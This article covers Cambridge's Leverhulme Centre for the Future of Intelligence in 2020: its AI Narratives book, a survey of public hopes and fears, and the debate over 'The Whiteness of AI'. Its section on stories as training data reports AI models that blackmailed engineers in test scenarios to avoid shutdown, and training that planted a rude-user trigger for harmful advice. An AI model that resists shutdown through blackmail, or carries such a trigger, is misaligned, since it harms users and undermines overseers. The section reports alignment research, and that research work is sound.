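# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2020: AI narratives and race

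## The centre and its research programme at the start of 2020

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on people and societies. In 2020 its researchers published *AI Narratives*, a book on the history of stories about intelligent machines, and "The Whiteness of AI", a paper arguing that people mostly imagine such machines as White. Some of their colleagues wrote about using AI in the pandemic and about risks from far more advanced systems. People remember the year mainly for the paper on race, which the university publicised on 6 August 2020. The paper extended the discussion of AI and race from biased software to the look of robots, stock photographs and film characters.

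The centre began amid talk of superhuman machines. Its funding, its staff and its ties to a neighbouring centre partly explain why it went on to produce literary history and an argument about race.

### Founding and money

On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant for the new centre from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The proposal came from two Cambridge centres: CRASSH, which hosts work in the humanities and social sciences, and CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. The press release, preserved in CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), began with the prospect of human-level AI within the century and of much more intelligent machines after that. In it, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University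 of California, Berkeley, and a partner in the project, suggested that this would be "the biggest event in human history". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* counts the founding of the centre and of OpenAI among the signs that worry about dangerous AI was becoming mainstream in 2015.

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge (2016) presented it as the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits, in the short and long term. Its novelty was in studying near-term questions alongside long-term ones. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, already specialised in smarter-than-human AI. The institute was one of CFI's partners, and Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*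 (2015) that the money would let it expand its own research. The university's list of opening topics was mostly near-term: the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the implications of AI for democracy. A fuller list in Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* also included more speculative projects, such as one on aligning AI with human values.

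The centre's £10 million grant was large for a subject of this kind in 2015. Huw Price, the centre's first academic director, wrote in an undated newsletter article that the grant ran for ten years and that CFI then had ten projects, most of them employing at least one postdoctoral researcher. He called these projects the "root structure" of a new research community (Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). An even split would give each project only about £100,000 a year, roughly enough for one researcher with overheads.

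The Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind, Google's AI company, jointly funded a CFI project on how different regions of the world imagine AI. DeepMind was also an industry partner in CFI's research on the nature of intelligence and employed one of the researchers on that work, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. These ties do not show that DeepMind influenced what anyone wrote, but they are relevant because CFI staff advised governments on how to govern such companies.

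### AI ethics and AI safety

The near and far halves of CFI's mission drew on two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is the study of whether people build and use AI systems rightly, including whether a system treats groups fairly, who is responsible for its mistakes and how it affects privacy. Most of this work concerns systems already in use, and many of its researchers come from philosophy, law and the social sciences. AI safety is the study of how to make a system reliably do what its makers intend, and how to prevent serious harm when it doesn't. Its researchers, many of them computer scientists, pay particular attention to systems much more capable than the present ones.

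Someone in AI ethics looking at software that ranks job applicants would want to know whether it marks down women and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Someone in AI safety might ask whether the software has learned the goal its designers intended or only a stand-in that scored well in training, because the same fault in a far more powerful system could be impossible to undo.

The border between AI safety and AI ethics is blurry. CFI's value alignment project looked for ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. That is a standard safety problem, but it is hard to work on for long without asking whose values, which is an ethical question. Price and the philosopher Karina Vold raised a similar issue in a 2018 article that appears on CFI's page about Price. They asked whether powerful AI, if it has to stay aligned with human values, will eventually have to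 police them. Safety can also concern the present, as when a driverless car misreads a road sign.

### The people

Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director in 2020, had held the post since July 2016. He has a PhD in philosophy from Cambridge and spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stephen Cave*. In an interview for Armstrong (2017), *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, Cave said that he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, which would deprive society of the benefits of AI, was as big a risk as the technology itself. He also worried about people losing their skills to machines.

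In the same interview, Cave said that Western philosophy had a long tradition of holding that the intelligent should rule, and that men in the West had justified denying women the vote by claiming to be cleverer. The link he drew between intelligence and power anticipates the 2020 paper on race. He also wanted to see more research on how different cultures perceive AI, and CFI later set up a project on this, Global AI Narratives.

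Cave's government experience also seems to have helped. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. Universities write such pages to advertise their influence, so the claim may be overstated. But the page also quotes Cora Govett, a civil servant who worked on the new body, as saying that Cave "heavily shaped" its early programme of work.

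Kanta Dihal, who wrote "The Whiteness of AI" with Cave, had a background in science communication. Her Oxford doctoral thesis was titled "The Stories of Quantum Physics", according to her author profile at The Conversation. Her first job at CFI combined postdoctoral research on AI narratives with coordinating the centre's research projects. By about 2021 she was a research fellow leading two projects, Global AI Narratives and Decolonizing AI, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Kanta Dihal*. Sarah Dillon, the third editor of *AI Narratives*, taught literature and film in Cambridge's Faculty of English. She directed CFI's programme AI: Narratives and Justice, according to CogX's *Dr Sarah Dillon*.

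Price retired from Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy in 2020 but stayed on as academic director of CFI until October 2021. As of 2026, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director and Cave is academic director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The institute now houses both CFI and CSER.

### CFI and CSER

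Price had also co-founded CSER, with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. CSER's researchers study global catastrophes and anything that might cause them or teach something about them. The papers that CSER (2020) reported early in the year included one on coinage and army size in the Roman Empire and another on household debt after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. CFI's researchers study whatever effects AI might have, catastrophic or not. Both remits include advanced AI that threatens human survival, and the centres shared people in that area.

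Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the most senior of them, was CSER's founding executive director and a co-founder of CFI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*. He works on foresight and the governance of AI, and directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, which CFI and CSER run together.

Jess Whittlestone joined CFI in 2018 and worked across both centres. She had studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and taken a PhD in behavioural science at Warwick. During the PhD she worked part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021) she recalled that officials were keen to use machine learning without really understanding what it could do. She also said that the usual picture of long-term risk, in which AI matches or passes human intelligence and people lose control of their future, was too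 narrow. She thought that scenario was worth preparing for, but she was also mapping ways in which less capable systems could contribute to extreme harm.

CFI and CSER also shared some hiring and publications. Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who held a senior fellowship at CFI, together recruited John Burden to study paradigms of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and their risks, starting in July 2020. In its report for January to June, CSER (2020) counted among its own papers one on moving beyond the division between near-term and long-term AI ethics. In its next report, CSER (2020) also included a paper on "ethics with urgency", the idea that ethical review of AI in an emergency should keep pace with its use. Both papers were also part of CFI's work that year, so anyone who counts papers to measure how CFI divided its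 effort will include some that CSER also counted.

The centres' public positions were also close, at least in January 2021. That month Cave, for CFI, and Simon Beard, for CSER, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on national risk planning whose members included Martin Rees (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Cave objected to treating AI as one separate item on a list of risks. He said that a committee that had looked at steam engines that way 200 years earlier might have made rules against explosions and missed the industrialisation of warfare. He wanted the government to start with bad outcomes, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask which technologies make them more likely. Beard complained that official planning looked only at the immediate future and gave very little attention to risks that arise from whole systems.

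### Programmes and closed projects

By 2020 CFI had finished, or was finishing, much of its original research. Its *Completed Projects* archive now lists ten projects, including one on value alignment. In another, researchers drew on several disciplines to study how to regulate autonomous weapons. The project on politics and democracy covered what kind of politics could control AI and what would happen to accountability and representation. Others dealt with forecasting AI breakthroughs, whether AI systems could count as persons, and the ethics of augmenting human intelligence.

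Three project leaders, the political theorist David Runciman and the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, finished their terms in March 2020. This suggests that a first round of work ended around then, but the archive does not record when each project closed, and some may have ended earlier or slightly later.

CFI had grouped its work into larger programmes. According to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Stephen Cave*, a biography from about 2021, Cave oversaw researchers in five of them. The Kinds of Intelligence programme was running at the start of 2020. Its reading group met on Thursday mornings in CFI's boardroom in Lent term, and its texts included a paper by François Chollet on how to measure intelligence, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (Lent 2020)* (2020). The programme's researchers compared machines,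 humans and other animals to map the possible forms of intelligence, partly to make better predictions about general AI. CFI was in large part a network of people with jobs elsewhere. A staff list from around this period, on a page of the University of Cambridge's history and philosophy of science department, has ten people from six universities, only three of whom were postdocs.

AI: Trust and Society was closest to AI ethics as described above. Its members, led by the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, worked on the effects of AI on society at the time, including whether people could understand and rely on automated decisions. AI: Futures and Responsibility, which CFI shared with CSER, covered the long-term development of AI. CFI's *AI: Trust and society* and *AI: Futures and responsibility* both list Whittlestone, so the two programmes did not have entirely separate staff. The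 fifth programme was probably Philosophy and Ethics of AI. AI: Innovation & Praxis, which is on the current list, came later.

Dillon's programme, AI: Narratives and Justice, was growing. In an undated description that fits this period, the Leverhulme Centre listed two active projects and three in development. AI Narratives, a collaboration with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, dealt with the English-speaking West, and Global AI Narratives covered the same questions in other regions. The planned projects were on the history of AI, on gender, and on "decolonising" AI, meaning the study of how AI and the ways people imagine it can worsen or repair racial injustice.

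The centre archived its work on value alignment as its work on stories expanded, but there is little evidence that it was turning from safety to culture. The archived projects also include plenty of near-term work, such as projects on democracy and responsible innovation, and the joint programme with CSER still covered long-term risk. One of the partners, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016, also did technical research on alignment.

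## AI Narratives: how stories about machines are said to shape the technology

An AI narrative is any story or recurring portrayal of intelligent machines. *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, uses the term very broadly. Its introduction includes "any machine that is imagined as intelligent", a phrase that Henrickson (2020) quotes in a review of the book. Examples range from a bronze giant in a Greek legend to a film android, and include non-fiction such as a newspaper article about robots taking jobs. The main limit is geographical, as the book covers only the English-speaking West and the older European tradition behind it.

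Such a broad definition makes it harder to assess the book's main claim, that stories about AI shape AI. The claim is bold if it means that *The Terminator* changed what engineers built, but close to a truism if a company's research plan also counts as a story.

### From workshops to book

The project grew out of public discussions about machine learning that the Royal Society ran in 2016 and 2017. The society and CFI then held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018 for more than 150 people, including literary scholars, computer scientists, journalists and officials. Participants looked at which stories about intelligent machines are most common, and at what people who talk about AI could learn from earlier arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. The Royal Society published the conclusions in November 2018 in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and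 why they matter*. Oxford University Press published the book *AI Narratives* in 2020.

The Leverhulme grant funded all three editors, and the first project cost little beyond that. The university's case study in REF 2021's *Impact case study database* lists only £2,013 for 2017–18, from the Royal Society. The follow-on project, Global AI Narratives, received £175,000 over three years from DeepMind's ethics unit and £174,954 over four years from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Boeing separately paid £92,295 for Dillon and Olivia Belton to study how the public imagines pilotless aircraft. DeepMind and Boeing both had a commercial interest in whether people accept AI, one of the subjects these projects studied.

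### The argument and its evidence

The argument is that stories about AI shape what people expect of it, and that these expectations affect their decisions about how to build, use and govern it. Someone who has seen many films about robot uprisings, for example, may expect AI to be a humanoid machine that turns on its makers. Expectations like that influence which problems researchers choose, which products the public will accept and which dangers regulators worry about.

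According to the publisher's description of *AI Narratives*, the long history of such stories "shapes how the technology is developed, deployed, and regulated". The editors are more cautious in a passage that Henrickson quotes. They call stories "the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed", which does not necessarily mean that the stories affect that development.

The project included some qualitative work by Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard on what AI scientists read, which suggested that science fiction matters a good deal to them. But the Royal Society report also called for a large quantitative survey of how science fiction affects researchers' careers and choice of topics, so it evidently did not treat the question as settled.

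Workshop participants relied mostly on analogies with older technologies to explain how stories affect the public and regulators. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people still cited this as a typical inflated claim. Participants thought such hype had affected investment and policy. Some also thought frightening stories had done good by pushing nuclear engineers to take safety seriously. The debate over genetically modified crops became a proxy for wider worries about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism.

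These comparisons are useful, but they came from the recollections of people who took part in the debates, and it is hard to separate the effects of stories from those of events. After the nuclear accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, people might have demanded strict rules whatever films they had seen.

### Hopes, fears and "scary robots"

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and Dihal sorted Western, English-language stories about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of living forever comes with the fear of becoming less than human. The hope of freedom from work comes with the fear of becoming useless, and the hope of machines that satisfy every desire comes with the fear of no longer needing other people. The last hope is dominance, or power over enemies, and its matching fear is an uprising, because an army of machines strong enough to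 protect its owners could also overthrow them. Cave and Dihal argued that the hopes are unstable because whatever would fulfil them also makes the fears possible.

In *Scary Robots*, also from 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of the British public from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear. They said whether they had come across it before, then rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

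| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

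Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. Even the gratification scenario, in which AI becomes "the perfect friend", worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues inferred from this that respondents saw the fear behind the hope. That seems plausible, although some of the wording was muddled. The obsolescence scenario mentioned jobs, relationships and socialising, and the researchers admitted that this made it overlap with alienation.

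They had also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops.

The survey is good evidence of what people in Britain expected before chatbots became common, but much weaker evidence of where those expectations came from. Only 14 people mentioned a work of fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but nobody had asked them for their sources. The results on social class are harder to reconcile with the theory. Poorer and less educated respondents were less likely than others to have heard of the uprising scenario (39% against 47%), even though British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator next to news about AI. If seeing the story were enough to make people aware of the idea, these respondents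 should probably have been more likely to have heard of it.

### Inside the book

The first part of *AI Narratives* has seven chapters, covering ancient Greece to modernism. The second part has nine chapters on themes from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, such as cybernetics, cyberpunk and sex robots.

Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas start with Homer. In the *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants that can think and speak, and in the *Odyssey*, the Phaeacians own ships that steer themselves. Liveley and Thomas argue that the machines have only limited independence, because the ships run on human knowledge and the attendants exist only to serve. They see these machines as artificial slaves, above a tool such as an oar but below a person. E. R. Truitt finds something similar in the Middle Ages. In *Perceval*, a twelfth-century poem by Chrétien de Troyes, two mechanical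 sentries guard a knight's pavilion and keep out anyone without noble blood. According to Davidson's *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, they also sound an alarm if a woman who is not a virgin tries to enter.

The parallel with modern surveillance is striking, but it doesn't show that the stories influenced the technology. Few people who design security systems have read Chrétien. Perhaps the powerful in every age want much the same things from their tools, and the stories reflect those wants without causing them.

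Dihal's chapter, "Enslaved Minds", is about robot revolts. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from a word for forced labour. His robots rebel and destroy their masters. Dihal points to a contradiction in such stories, where the owners want a machine clever enough to do a person's work but also want to treat it as a thing. The cleverer the machine, the harder that is to justify and the more dangerous it becomes. She argues that such a machine might be right to resist. In her reading, uprising stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" more than the current state of AI. She and Cave took up the racial side of this history in "The Whiteness of AI".

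If Dihal is right, films about robot rebellion are a poor guide to what real systems will do, but people could still be right to worry about losing control of AI. A fear rooted in slavery can turn out to be justified for technical reasons unrelated to resentment or revolt.

For his chapter, Gabriel Recchia used computational methods to search a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that "control" was a recurring word in films about AI. In these films, people lose control because circuits fail or robots rebel, whereas real systems are more likely to do exactly what their instructions reward, with results nobody wanted. His example is a robot that flings a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. He thought it a shame that films so rarely show failures like this, which is close to what AI safety researchers complain about. Recchia measured what is in the films,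 however, so his findings can't show how they affect audiences.

Cave writes about mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer so that it outlives the body. Cave argues that works presented as non-fiction did much to win support for uploading, while novelists such as William Gibson and Greg Egan explored what could go wrong. This reverses the usual picture of Hollywood distorting sober science. A mind without a body might not stay sane. The copy might not be the same person, especially if someone made two of them. An uploaded mind would still depend on limited hardware and software, and Davidson adds that a company or government would probably own them.

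Henrickson praised the chapters for balancing historical context with sharp analysis, and recommended them for teaching. But she complained that the contributors rarely cite one another, so examples such as *Blade Runner* recur. She also wanted more on non-fiction and on whether machines could be intellectually independent of humans, and she thought the analyses mostly restate what people already accept. The point about non-fiction is probably the most serious, because regulators and researchers read forecasts and policy reports as well as novels. Cave's chapter suggests how much the book might have gained from more work on such texts.

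Davidson, who works on storytelling for social causes, was more enthusiastic. He thought the book explained why AI's current course seems inevitable, and even why its biggest investors have drawn close to the far right. A history of robot stories can suggest such links but can't establish them.

### Influence on policy and on the technology

The project changed what some British policymakers talked about. In 2017 the team presented to the House of Lords committee on AI. According to the REF 2021 case study, the committee's chair called the team's contribution "revelatory" and said that members had not previously thought in this way about how fiction affects public perception. The committee's report of April 2018 has a chapter on public engagement with AI. The AI Council, an expert body that advised the government, later set up a working group on narratives, and its chair said the project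 had directly influenced this decision.

Cambridge wrote this case study for REF 2021, a national assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities receive, so it had a strong incentive to choose flattering evidence. The account by Tabitha Goldstaub, the council's chair, may well be accurate, but she had ties to the project. She had spoken at the fourth workshop and was a co-founder of CogX, a technology festival that had drawn on the project's work for its talks.

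The Royal Society report cites the Lords committee to support the idea that people get their expectations of AI partly from common stories. Cave and colleagues open their survey paper with the committee's view that many hopes and fears about AI are "out of kilter with reality". But the project's team had briefed the committee on the subject, so the committee's report is not really independent support, although the committee heard from many people and may have reached these views anyway.

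There is much less evidence that the project, or the stories it studied, changed the technology. DeepMind used an essay by Cave and Dihal to shape a discussion about public debate on AI ethics. Boeing said that Dillon's findings would help its future research on autonomous systems. The case study doesn't record either company designing anything differently. This kind of influence is hard to document, and the university had to submit its evidence soon after the book came out, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much. Still, the part of the claim about how people build AI had the least evidence in 2020.

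### Beyond the English-speaking West

The 2018 report had already identified the restriction to the West as a weakness. It contrasted the Terminator, Britain's favourite picture of AI, with Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat who plays a similar role in Japan. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) collected the results of the Global AI Narratives project, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Its topics include robots with artificial emotions in Japan, government plans for AI in South Korea and the science fiction of the Indian film-maker Satyajit Ray. Abeba Birhane wrote on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, and Rachel Adams, now CFI's executive director, also contributed a chapter.

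The new volume fills much of the gap in coverage. It could also help with the causal question by allowing comparisons between places with different stories. If stories matter, people who grew up with Doraemon should be more relaxed about machine companions, and the survey paper mentions evidence that people in Japan and South Korea like the idea of AI as a friend more than the British do. But these countries also differ in religion, industry and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stories.

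### Stories as training data

The argument so far has been that stories influence machines through people. Stories can also influence language models, the systems behind chatbots, more directly, because these models learn from huge collections of text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. If a model picks up habits from characters in its training text, a story could affect the technology without changing anyone's mind. Researchers can test this by training the same model on different texts.

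In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained with most discussion of AI removed. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, while adding examples of good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

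Text about AI in a model's training data can change how the model acts, at least on simple tests. The effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios that none of the artificial documents covered, where the rate dropped from 40% to 6%. The bad examples made no difference there. The good examples also kept their advantage after the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction, so this is a test of AI narratives in the editors' broad sense, and the main results don't show how much of the effect comes from fiction.

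In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to fix a fault in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier about how AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. They trained models on new stories in which AI characters act well, and misbehaviour fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that combined such stories with documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The role of science fiction is still an inference, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones.

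Stories can shape AI models even when they aren't about machines, an influence that a history of robot stories would miss. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one. Models also took on more traits from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones.

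But later training can easily undo such effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, using 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheaper crew, and the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. The paper also cites OpenAI researchers who found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear once a model is trained in reasoning.

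Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through later training. The difference may depend on whether that training counteracts the stories' effects or affects other behaviour. If so, stories matter most in situations that developers did not think to train for.

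## The Whiteness of AI: the argument, its evidence and its critics

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as White, and that this comes from old ideas about who is clever and fit to rule. They write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, and much of the dispute over the paper is about how far a machine that is white in colour also counts as White.

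*Philosophy & Technology* received "The Whiteness of AI" on 3 January 2020, accepted it on 28 June and published it on 6 August. The paper came out during a summer of protests over race, but it was not a response to them. Its image searches date from 13 April, so Cave and Dihal were still revising it that spring.

Cave had set out much of the history behind the argument in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), presented at a conference in February. The paper starts with Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and Aristotle, who held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. Christian Europe cared more about piety and inherited rank, but the idea returned in the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted to justify ruling other peoples. Early intelligence testers often shared it. Carl Brigham, who created the first SAT, the American college entrance test, used army test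 results to rank races and later admitted that the analysis was baseless. Cave takes no side on whether intelligence tests are sound science.

He suggests five ways in which this history may affect debates about AI. People may overrate intelligence as the source of everything good in civilisation. A field whose members prize brilliance may put off women and Black people. Hopes that AI will solve climate change may distract from cutting consumption, and worry about lawyers' jobs may draw attention away from poorer people. Privileged men may fear superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any human, because their own status rests on being the cleverest. The suggestion about brilliance has the best support. A study found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members value brilliance more, though other differences between the fields might explain that. The suggestion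 about privileged men might explain who fears superintelligence, but the fear could still be justified.

Cave and Dihal apply this history to machines using two ideas from the study of race. Racialisation means giving a person or machine features, such as skin colour, voice, name or dialect, by which people assign them to a race. The White racial frame, a term Joe Feagin coined in 2006, is the set of stereotypes, images, emotions and stories that uphold a racial hierarchy with White people at the top. Their argument depends on two premises: that people see machines as having a race, and that the race they see in AI is mostly White.

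### Do people see race in a robot?

The main evidence for the first premise comes from experiments with pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot. For *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recoloured the pictures to match the skin of White and Black people and asked participants what race the robot was. According to Cave and Dihal, 53% to 70% of participants, depending on the experiment, gave the race that matched the colouring, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

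Asking people what race a robot is suggests that it has one, even if the list of answers includes a way to opt out. A better test, as Sparrow (2019) proposes in *Do robots have race?*, would be to ask people to describe robots in their own words and see whether they mention race. Sparrow, a philosopher, was one of Bartneck's co-authors.

Bartneck and colleagues also tested behaviour with a video game that psychologists had designed to study racial bias in shooting. Players must shoot men holding guns and spare men holding harmless objects. In the original 2002 study, players shot armed Black men faster than armed White men and were quicker to spare unarmed White men. In the new study, players showed a similar bias towards the recoloured robots.

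In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) objected that participants had answered questions about Black and White Americans before playing, which could have brought stereotypes to mind. They ran an experiment without such questions, in which 198 people watched videos of a black or a white toy-sized robot acting happy or angry. The viewers judged the two robots' emotions similarly.

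Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, then reran the shooting game with only robots and left questions about the robots' race until the end. The 106 players still showed some bias, taking 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed Black robot than an unarmed White one, but there was no significant difference for armed robots or in accuracy. In a second experiment, with 312 players, the researchers added a brown robot and the overall bias disappeared. Cave and Dihal cite this paper as further evidence of the bias but don't mention the second experiment, and the sentence they quote from it describes the 2018 study.

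"The Whiteness of AI" also cites a 2018 study by Strait and colleagues of online comments on videos of three female androids (robots built to look human). The Black and Asian androids each drew more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one. Free-form comments are probably better evidence of everyday prejudice than a shooting game, but the videos may have differed in more than race.

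Overall, the evidence supports the first premise. People readily assign a race to a robot with human skin tones, but the effect on how they treat it seems to depend a lot on the situation.

### How White is AI?

To support the second premise, Cave and Dihal look at robots, voice assistants, stock images and films. On robots, they mostly quote other researchers, including Riek and Howard, who proposed a code of ethics for robotics in 2014. Riek and Howard wrote that most androids are "Asian or Caucasian in their features", which is good evidence that Black androids are rare, but not that androids are mostly White.

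Sparrow has better numbers. He went through 125 humanoid robots in a research database and found that 90 were wholly or mostly white. Another 16 were silver, 14 were brightly coloured and only three were black or brown.

The step from white plastic to White ethnicity is the weakest part of the argument about colour. Bartneck's experiment can't support it, because the "White" robot there had the skin tone of a White person, not the colour of white plastic. Quillette's *The White of the AI*, a hostile essay in an online magazine, argues that plastic is naturally white and that a white robot no more suggests a White person than a white bathtub does. That comparison is too quick, because a bathtub doesn't have a face. But researchers could easily test whether people see a plain white Nao as White, and Cave and Dihal cite only a remark by Bartneck's team that such robots are "presumably White".

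The evidence on voice assistants is anecdotal but more informative about motives. The paper repeats a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* about a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. His team had worked on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Benjamin also describes a Black computer scientist who gave his app a White voice to avoid friction. So at least some designers know what they are choosing. ELIZA, a text chatbot from 1966, is a weaker example. It is classed as White because it used standard English with no cultural markers, but that test would make almost any program that writes formal English White.

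To find stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches through Tor, a browser that kept their location and search history from affecting the results. Many results for "artificial intelligence" were abstract pictures of brains and circuits. The paper identifies only four that suggested a race, two with White human hands and two with white robots. The results for "artificial intelligence robot" were much more uniform, but Quillette points out that the 18 pictures show fewer than ten different robots. Google tends to rank widely used pictures highly, so these results matter more than a random sample of the same size would, but they only illustrate a pattern and don't measure how common it is.

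"The Whiteness of AI" cites many familiar films, including characters such as the Terminator, RoboCop, the androids of *Blade Runner*, and the voices of HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Samantha in *Her*. It doesn't compare how often AI and human characters are White. White actors have played most leading roles in Hollywood, so a list of White robots doesn't show that AI characters are Whiter than the human characters around them.

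### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that most Western designers and film-makers are White and treat Whiteness as the default human look. Cave and Dihal accept this as part of the answer but object that the same industries often portray aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have seen a West Indian caricature in Jar Jar Binks from *Star Wars*. They argue that film-makers who can imagine non-White aliens must have some further reason for making AI White.

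This objection seems weaker on closer inspection. Superman and Spock are aliens too, and both usually look White. Writers also intend most aliens to seem foreign, whereas people build robots, often in their own image. If makers do copy themselves, robots from other countries should look different, and some do. Sparrow mentions a robot copy that the Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built of himself, and a robot from the United Arab Emirates with olive skin and a turban.

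Cave and Dihal put more weight on the intelligence, professional skill and power that people expect of AI. They argue that the White racial frame has long reserved these qualities for White people, so a culture that imagines a machine with them imagines a White one. They also argue that White audiences can picture only superior versions of themselves taking over, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. They think this is why even films modelled on slave revolts, the subject of Dihal's chapter in *AI Narratives*, have White rebels.

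A more recent experiment supports the argument's claim about professional work. He, Zhang and Barfield (2025), in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, asked 421 Americans, about equal numbers of them Black, Latino, White and Asian, to choose a robot for each of four settings. The robots came in four skin tones plus silver and teal.

| Setting | Chose the lightest skin tone | Chose the darkest skin tone | Chose silver or teal |
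|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Tutoring | 23.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction | 8.8% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports | 8.1% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

Participants chose the lightest robots most often for hospitals and tutoring, and the darkest for building sites and sports fields. But White participants chose the lightest robot for the hospital least often (17.1%) and Asian participants most often (37.9%). Cave and Dihal write of associations in "the White imagination", but on these figures the association is at least as strong among participants who were not White.

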